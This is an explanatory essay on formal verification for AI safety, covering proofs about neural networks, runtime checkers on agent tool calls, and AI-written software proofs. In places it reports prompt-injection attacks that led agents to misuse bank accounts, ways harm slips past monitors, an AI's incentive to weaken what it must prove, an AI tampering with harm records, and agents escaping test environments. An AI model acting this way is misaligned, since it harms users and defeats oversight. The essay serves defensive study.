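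Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences containing a repeated name, and tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same token if every embedding value changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on every sentence for one head and on only one sentence for the other. Looking at the sentences one at a time would not reveal this difference. At 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads. Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so these proofs don't cover replacing a single word. Their results for several layers are weaker than a full proof because they rely on a sampled estimate of the error, multiplied by a safety factor.

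Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did consider changes of wording. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers and reading the labels of the stand-in's active units. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a request about growing a pathogen activates units labelled with the biological sense of "culture". After a small rewording, the active units' labels are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

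Researchers used a neural-network verifier to bound how far the output of a stand-in for a network layer can differ from the real layer's output when words are swapped for synonyms. On GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active units that the unit would stay in the top 20 under such changes. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym.

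Proofs for individual layers combine into a proof for the whole model only if everything one layer can output lies inside the region proved for the next. The proved regions are still too small for that, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a complete proof at GPT-2's scale, but only for the task of closing quotation marks. The proof covers a specially constructed replacement, not the mechanism inside the original model, and the paper reports a counterexample outside the declared set of prompts.

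For larger models, most guarantees concern something around the network. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists several kinds, including Erase-and-Check, a filter for prompts that contain text added to get past a model's safeguards. One variant checks the prompt as received, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a limit. It rejects the prompt if any of these versions looks harmful. If the filter would catch a harmful request on its own, it will also catch that request with tokens added at the end, up to the limit, because one of the versions it checks is the original request. The proof is valid for a model of any size, but it gives no protection against a harmful request that the filter wouldn't recognise on its own. Other methods give statistical guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, seeks to bound the probability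 of rare unsafe outputs.

Frontier models are much larger than the networks in the 2026 competition. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues write in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 200 billion is about 1,400 times the size of the competition's largest network and more than two million times the size of its vision transformers.

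The properties differ even more. A competition problem might be to check whether an image keeps its label when each pixel changes by one step of brightness. The set of problems closest to chatbot safety uses networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The property must hold for every point in a box around the encodings of several paraphrases, so a counterexample may be a point that doesn't match any real sentence. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that even identifying the right properties is harder for models that generate text than for classifiers.

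### Why a faster solver would not prove honesty

Even if a solver could handle a frontier model, a company that wanted to prove its model never deceives users would first have to define deception in terms of the model's inputs, outputs, weights and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). There is no agreed way to do this.

A rule about a model's outputs alone can't define deception. If it forbids false statements, it counts honest mistakes as deception and allows true statements that the model chose in order to mislead. Deceiving people usually means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so a better definition would have to refer to what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

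Researchers could train a detector that reads a model's activations and estimates whether it believes a statement. A verifier might then prove that the model never asserts something the detector marks as disbelieved, at least over some region of inputs. But the detector might be responding to something else, such as whether a statement is widely accepted, in which case the model could deceive people without violating the proven property. Ladner and Althoff raise a related problem with their stand-ins, which may have too few units to represent an unsafe concept even when they closely match a layer. An auditor would then never see that concept.

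A faster solver could tell people whether a model satisfies the definition they chose, but not whether satisfying it makes the model honest.

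## Checking each action as the system runs

Engineers can stop an AI from overspending a budget or driving too close to the car in front without defining honesty. They can put a checker between the AI and the world, as in the gatekeeper design, without proving anything about the AI model itself. The proof is then about each action and a model of its consequences, regardless of how many parameters the AI has.

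### Barrier functions and shields

In a car or a robot, the check has to come early, because rejecting a command doesn't help once a car is too close to an obstacle to stop. Engineers therefore look for a set of safe states that a backup controller can always keep the system inside.

A barrier function h describes such a region. It gives each state a number, which is negative for every unsafe state, and the region consists of the states where h is at least zero. At every state in the region, some available action must satisfy

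dh/dt ≥ −c·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and c is a positive constant. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and can't fall at all once it gets there. If the system always takes such an action, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−ct), which is never negative, so the system never leaves the region.

In the braking example, the spare distance h = d − v²/(2a) is a barrier function. If the car brakes at b m/s², h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a), so the condition requires b to be at least a(1 − ch/v). With v = 20 m/s, maximum braking a = 5 m/s² and c = 0.5 per second, the car may hold its speed when the gap is 80 metres. At 50 metres it must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A filter can let an AI drive the car and step in only when the AI brakes less than this minimum.

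An engineer can write down h by hand for one car and one obstacle, but often nobody knows a suitable formula. In those cases, researchers train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as h. They sample many states and penalise the network if it gives an unsafe state a value of zero or more, gives a starting state a negative value, or breaks the condition on dh/dt. A low penalty only shows that the network does well on the sampled states, so a verifier then searches the whole region for a violation, using methods like those in the verification competition. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves there is none, the certificate holds throughout the region, under the assumed model of how the system moves.

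This works best for systems with few variables. Splitting each variable into 100 ranges gives a million boxes to check for three variables, but 10²⁴ for the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion. Good bounds let a verifier use larger boxes, but the number of boxes still tends to grow quickly as variables are added.

When a system has a manageable number of states, a computer can find the safe region without a formula. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per metre and must never run flat away from its charger. The computer first rules out every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge left. It then rules out any state from which every move leads to a ruled-out state, such as being two metres away with one unit of charge, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states, which have at least as many units of charge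 as metres to the charger, form the safe region. A program called a shield lets the AI move the robot freely within this region and blocks any move that would leave it. In this model, the shield blocks a move only if the robot would be certain to run flat away from its charger after making it.

### Mobileye's driving rules

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, published rules of this kind for road traffic in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Unlike the braking example, they deal with obstacles that move. A car at speed v, following another at speed w, must keep a gap of at least

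vr + ½pr² + (v + pr)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here r is the following car's response time, p is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and B is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with r = 0.5 seconds, p = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². The following car covers about 10 metres before it responds and 44 metres while braking. The car in front takes 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least about 29 metres. If the gap becomes too short, the following car must brake at b or harder once its response time has passed.

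Other rules cover changing lanes, right of way and places where the view is blocked. Mobileye argues that a car obeying all the rules never causes a collision, and that there would be no collisions if every car obeyed them. But a car that obeys them can still be in a crash. If the car in front hits a wall and stops instantly, the following car needs 54 metres to stop and has only 29. Requiring a 54-metre gap everywhere would cover this case, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

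### Checking an agent's tool calls

AI agents act through tool calls, such as a command to cancel a booking or send a payment. A program can check each call against a formal policy before carrying it out. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a service that does this. But most organisations have their policies only in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal rules.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies into rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate them, so no conversation could get past that point. Simple automatic checks, without a theorem prover, repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. When the researchers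 turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

In simulated conversations without the remaining rules, 66.3% of the calls that changed an airline booking or other record broke the policy, most often because the agent hadn't asked the customer to confirm. Adding the rules cut that rate to 2.6%. For the retailer, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the rules, but it completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

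Yu and colleagues also tested whether instructions planted in files and messages could make an agent misuse a bank account. The rules reduced the success rate of these attacks from 46.5% to zero, but also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. In other kinds of work, success on ordinary tasks fell much further, by up to 76 percentage points. Those tasks often required the agent to act on names or addresses it had read, and the planted instructions also relied on the agent acting on what it read, so the rules couldn't distinguish the two.

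Blocking a call can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent first write a plan, which a verifier checks against the policy. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that would cancel a flight booking before checking whether the customer has already flown. A monitor then checks each call as the agent works, because agents don't always follow their plans. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

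On 207 tasks with each of four language models, this system broke none of the formal rules, while no alternative obeyed them on more than 93% of tasks in any test. The lack of violations is unsurprising, since the monitor blocks any call that would break these rules. The gain in useful work is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Each airline task cost about 80 cents, up from 32 cents without any safeguards. The researchers needed a few hours to formalise the policy for each set of tasks, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

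Coding agents are harder to check because one command can run a whole program. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files, records what it does, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. The system also tracks where sensitive information goes, so an agent may upload a harmless report, but the same upload command fails if the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report. The team proved in Lean that the system's 24 rules enforce seven properties over any number of steps, including that secret data never leaves the local network.

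They replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some containing an attack, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor from Anthropic in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

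Some of Tether's mistakes came from commands that search every file in a folder. Tether can detect that such a command opened a secret file but not whether the agent used the contents, so it treats them as used. The 100% figure covers only attacks made of actions that Tether can model. The researchers excluded runs that used background processes or database queries, and attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges. The proof also depends on Tether recording each command's effects correctly, which the researchers tested but did not prove. Their own attacks exposed gaps in this recording, which they then fixed.

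### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

AWS also sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers. A language model translates a company's policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into logic, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree.

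*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park with complicated prices. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds that it is enough, because buying $15 of park credit for $9 reduces the total cost, including tax, to $35.34. Two language models had reviewed the chatbot's answer and accepted it.

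AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A customer might misread this figure as the share of correct answers that the service approves, which was only 14.9% (169 of 1,131) in the main test in the paper by An and colleagues. The service also approved 10 of the 558 answers that it should have rejected.

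The paper reports 99.4% soundness, which it defines as the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrongful approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, so an approval did not prove that the answer was correct.

These results used policies that no expert had corrected. In a small test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrongful approvals from two to none. A chatbot can also use the solver's explanations to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9% to 46%. An and colleagues consider the low approval rate acceptable because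 a company can send the remaining answers to its staff, but this saves less work when most correct answers are sent to them.

### Agents that must supply a proof

A policy's author has to anticipate which actions could cause trouble. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes giving that work to the agent. The people involved state what must remain true, and the agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call keeps those statements true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid.

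For each call, the agent has to prove that every state the tool's model allows during the call satisfies the contract, in every situation that fits what the agent can see. It also has to prove that the model allows at least one such state, because otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. Suppose a contract sets a budget of €2,000, the agent has spent €900, and the payment tool may add a fee of up to 5%. The agent can prove that paying €1,000 is safe, since the total can't exceed €1,950. It can't prove this for €1,060, which could bring the total to €2,013.

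In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to book a trip and get a visa. Under the contract, hotels must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission but has no rating yet. Later, the AI receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks both actions because no valid proof exists, without having to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud. When the AI proves that it has made the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family can't withhold the money.

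Ciliberto and colleagues proved in Lean that the contract holds whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. The result assumes that the tools behave as their models describe and that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. In the example, the result also relies on a language model's hotel ratings, which a cleverly written hotel description could influence. The paper leaves open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

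### Bounding the chance of harm

All these checkers need someone to write down how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a checker can guarantee when it is not known which of many theories of the world is true. The checker starts with a prior probability for each theory, then updates these by Bayes' rule as data arrive to get posterior probabilities.

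Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is about 0.9%, but that isn't an upper limit, because the chance is higher if the second or third theory is true. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe but would block almost every action, since some far-fetched theory will predict harm from it.

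The paper's compromise is to rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, so the bound always holds.

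With α = 0.05, the checker keeps the first two theories and the bound is 2%. But if the true theory had a prior of 10%, the guaranteed confidence is less than 50%. For 90% confidence, α must be below 0.01, so the checker also keeps the third theory and the bound rises to 60%. With a million theories that start out equally likely, 90% confidence would require α below one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for data that are independent and come from an unchanging source. This bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much. An agent that learns as it acts also doesn't produce data that meet these conditions.

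A test of the method used a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 theories about how much each arm pays. The machine exploded if a payout was too high. With a small α, the checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the checker rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. At values in between, the checker did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

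The guarantee also requires that the true theory be on the list and that the computer calculate the posteriors accurately, which is far harder for the real world than for a slot machine. Harm must also appear in the data. As long as the system that records harm works, no data can distinguish the theory that an action causes harm from the theory that it causes a record of harm. An AI that tampered with the records would exploit this difference.

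Even when the bound on each action is valid, the risks add up, as they did for the power grid. With a limit of one in a million per action, the total risk over 100,000 actions could be as high as 10%. For a service that takes a million actions a day, the limit on total risk would reach 100% within a day, and the guarantee would no longer be useful.

Keeping the total risk below 1% over 100,000 actions requires limiting the risk of each action to one in ten million. Alternatively, the checker could give the whole deployment a risk budget, subtract the bound for each action, and switch to a backup when the budget runs out. If the bounds are 100 times too high, the budget runs out after one-hundredth as many actions as it should.

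### Harm that passes every check

The checker has to consider the whole sequence of actions, because an attacker who can't get an agent to pay out more than €1,000 at once can ask for nine payments of €1,000. A rule limiting the total would stop this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of such checks depends as much on what the log records as on what the rules can express. If the log records that an agent sent an email but not where the text came from, the checker can't determine whether the email leaked a confidential file, whatever its rules. If the attacker spreads the payments over several agents, each with its own log and budget, every checker may find only permitted behaviour.

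A sequence of actions can also cause harm that no rule covers. In the banking test by Yu and colleagues, the rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent responded to the planted instruction by sending money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

Some harm involves no tool call. An agent that isn't allowed to make a payment can persuade an employee to make it, and the transaction then never passes through the checker on the agent's calls. In another test by Yu and colleagues, one attack aimed only to change what the agent said to the user, so the rules had nothing to block. Amazon's service does check words, but only against a written policy. It can catch a false statement about refunds, but selective, true statements that push a customer towards a bad decision may break no rule.

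Errors in translating a policy into logic are hard to notice because the checker enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. The airline policy in the tests by Yu and colleagues forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a better cabin. The automatically translated rules blocked such upgrades. A second set, which the researchers had written by hand to measure violations, contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

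The original text is sometimes unclear. For example, the refund policy that An and colleagues studied offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

People also find it hard to tell what a formal policy permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time. A tool that describes the permitted requests in readable form and checks that description against the policy raised this to 93%.

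## Proving the software that AI writes

Proof has advanced faster for ordinary software than for neural networks or the physical world, partly because software runs on machines people designed. A processor's manual defines what every instruction does, so engineers can write a world model for a program without first working out how cells or economies behave. Some useful properties are also easy to state, such as that a program shouldn't crash or write outside the memory it has reserved. The main obstacle used to be labour, such as the 20 person-years that went into seL4, but language models can now do much of that work.

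### Guess, check and retry

Suppose an AI writes a program that finds the largest number in a list. The program stores the first number as m, goes through the rest in order, and replaces m whenever it finds a larger number. The specification requires m to be in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it.

Lists can have any length, so nobody can test every one. A proof needs an invariant, which here is that m is the largest of the first i numbers once the program has checked them. This is true after the first number, and each comparison keeps it true, so it is still true at the end of the list.

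The AI has to find that invariant. If it guesses that m is always the most recent number, the checker rejects the guess, because after the second step on the list 5, 3, m is 5, not 3. The AI can use the error message to try again, so a wrong guess only wastes time. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

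In 2024, DafnyBench tested whether language models could supply invariants and other hints for more than 750 programs averaging about 70 lines. The best model succeeded on 68%. VeruSAGE, from 2025, has 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in the programming language Rust, and the best combination of model and tools completed over 80%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. In both benchmarks, people had already written the specifications, and the researchers knew a proof existed.

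Larger projects still needed an expert at that stage. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the formal methods company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human project manager to guide it through the whole proof.

By September 2026, Claude could complete a very large proof mostly by itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year community effort in 2024 to produce such a proof.

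A company that wants a proof about its software first has to decide what to prove. Mathematicians didn't face this problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and has a meaning they agree on.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, found ready-made specifications in fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source libraries, components that many other programs rely on. Each test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

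In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each entry point, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).

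Fuzz tests can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. They do better than random testing because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can't show that no bugs remain.

The researchers automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then looked for proofs. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

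The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while nearly all of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. AI-written proofs may also be longer than necessary.

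Trying to prove the code correct also exposed bugs, because a proof step that Claude couldn't complete could point to one. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of the memory it had reserved, a fault that attackers can often exploit. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

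A library can satisfy the no-crash property without doing anything useful, so two further experiments went beyond it. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard.

In the other, researchers gave Claude a harder target, the programming language Python. The result was an interpreter for part of the language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the evidence that the description matches the Python people actually use comes from tests.

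### The computer in the proof

Claude's proofs are about compiled code rather than source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and one model of the processor works for every programming language. Developers also don't have to rewrite existing libraries in a language designed for verification.

But the proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified model of Linux, and musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

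The proofs cover the RISC-V versions of the libraries, which few people use. They are good evidence about the other versions, because a mistake in the source code will often cause trouble on every processor. But they don't prove anything about those versions, because a compiler produces different instructions for each processor. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover problems caused by running several threads at once, loading libraries while a program runs, or faulty hardware.

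Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for an x86 program that uses glibc. Before such a program reaches its own code, it typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as a RISC-V program with musl. For example, a start-up routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl, including 4 jumps to another part of the code, and 316 in glibc, including 45 jumps. Each jump can add cases to the proof.

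The theorem covers runs of one program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but the theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up. Leip lists several other assumptions, including that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test system and that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory. The second assumption may fail if the computer runs out of memory.

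### Signal's encryption

A messaging app can run for years without crashing and still leak everyone's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) described how a team of AI agents proved that part of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, protects its users' secrets.

People guide one agent as it writes the specifications. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it establishes the approved specification. This prevents the proof-writing agents from making their task easier by changing what they have to prove.

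The agents proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Their other proofs cover properties of authentication and of the handshake in which two phones first agree on a key.

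Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program that uses Signal's code for two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library. They don't cover group chats, for example.

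Accounts of these projects give different line counts. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, while Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) mentions more than three million. For the 123 libraries, Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the same total as OpenNET, but Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion.

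The length of the proofs matters less than the length of the specifications and the processor description, which people have to trust. For Signal, these total about 26,000 lines, which is 1/250 of the length of the proofs but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's code.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the program. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expertise in both, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But they cite research by other groups that supports it.

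Tolmach and Klaus discuss a September 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's software kits in a formal language, and got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find them. But they deny that it shows the remaining code is correct, because Claude wrote its own interpretation of the program and may have left something out. If the real program can fail halfway through saving a file and Claude's version can't, a proof about Claude's version won't show what happens to the file.

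Researchers have found that AI-written descriptions of software don't always match the code. In work on SysMoBench, a benchmark for such descriptions, researchers asked Claude to describe part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its records on several servers. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep the copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on how well they matched the code.

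One way to catch these errors is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, as the researchers did with Python. A program that translates code by fixed rules is safer than a language model, because fixing a mistake in a rule corrects every translation that used that rule. Engineers can also prove the translator correct, as they did with the compiler CompCert.

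Even with a perfect model of the program, the specification can be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. The researchers gave one system a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the claim faithfully except that it required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true and can be proved even though the original claim is false.

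No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. The same thing can happen with software if a specification assumes inputs that can never occur. One safeguard is to require an example that satisfies the premise, much as the Airlock requires agents to prove that the tool's model allows at least one outcome.

In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 89.5% of the translations passed a computer check of their form, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. A separate study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs found some that accepted wrong outputs and others that rejected correct ones. Language models that reviewed these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

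Some of these mistakes are accidental, but an AI rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. The Signal project addresses this by locking the specification before the proof search begins, though that doesn't help if the approved specification was already wrong.

Some choices also have no correct answer until people decide what they want. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Its designers might want to guarantee that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part of the program never blocks the others. They also have to decide whether to assume the computer can run out of memory. A prover can help only after someone has made those decisions.

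Keles argues that people should say which property has been proved about which software, rather than talk about "formally verified software". When verification took years, readers could assume that a respected research group had chosen a meaningful property, and other experts then spent years examining the result. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, which is too much for anyone to examine that closely.

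Keles adds that a bug report is easier to assess than a proof because a person can understand it and confirm the bug. The hundreds of bugs that Claude found may therefore persuade outsiders more than its 180 million lines of proof. Keles is optimistic about verifying components such as databases, which have clear rules. A good user interface has no mathematical definition, though engineers can still prove particular facts about an interface.

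### Verified programs that failed

Code with a valid proof can still fail. Developers used Lean to verify an implementation of the compression library zlib, and a tester then used Claude to look for faults in it. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no buffer overflows or other memory errors, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). But the tester found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

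The proofs established what they were meant to, and testing supported them, but anyone who used the program still had to run the faulty runtime. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime, which is a good reason to verify compiled code, as Anthropic and Zellic do.

Announcements can also make a proof sound broader than it is. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. After a later bug, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Someone who had read only the announcement could easily have expected the proofs to cover more of the system.

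Companies also argue over what they owe to customers who rely on the word "verified". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes a dispute over five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which specialises in verified cryptography. Symbolic Software says it proposed fixes, but Cryspen closed them and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

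Despite these cases, verification can still be useful. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Trying to prove a program correct forces a person or an AI to account for every case, including the ones a reviewer would skip.

### Protecting the systems around AI

AI companies depend on ordinary software to store model weights, keep agents inside their test environments and pass users' requests to the model. Bugs in this software could let an outsider steal the weights or let an agent escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The Keystone project aims to verify software that serves language models.

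A group from the policy research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and other institutions asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work on AI security mattered most. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, behind better permission systems for agents (third) and research into more secure AI-written code (fifth). The paper's example of formal verification was a mechanism that provably prevents an AI from sending out data without permission.

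The experts saw formal verification as important, but it wasn't among their top six measures for cost-effectiveness, which included shared resources on AI security and plans for responding to incidents. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations, including the one on formal verification, could help that company.

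Cheaper proofs remove only some of the obstacles. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies two besides cost. First, engineers may lack the tools, since an old programming language such as COBOL may have no precise mathematical description. Second, people may not adopt the verified code once it exists. Proofs about existing libraries reduce the second problem, but users still have to install the fixed versions, and a new release needs a new proof if the old one no longer applies.

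Attackers can also compromise code that provably matches its specification, but *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that they have to exploit either a difference between the specification and the real world or a side channel, which reveals information in a way the specification doesn't mention. For example, a program might check a password one letter at a time and stop at the first mistake. It would never accept a wrong password, but an attacker could measure how long each rejection took and work out the right one letter by letter. Engineers can prove that the timing doesn't depend on the password, but only if they think to include timing in the model.

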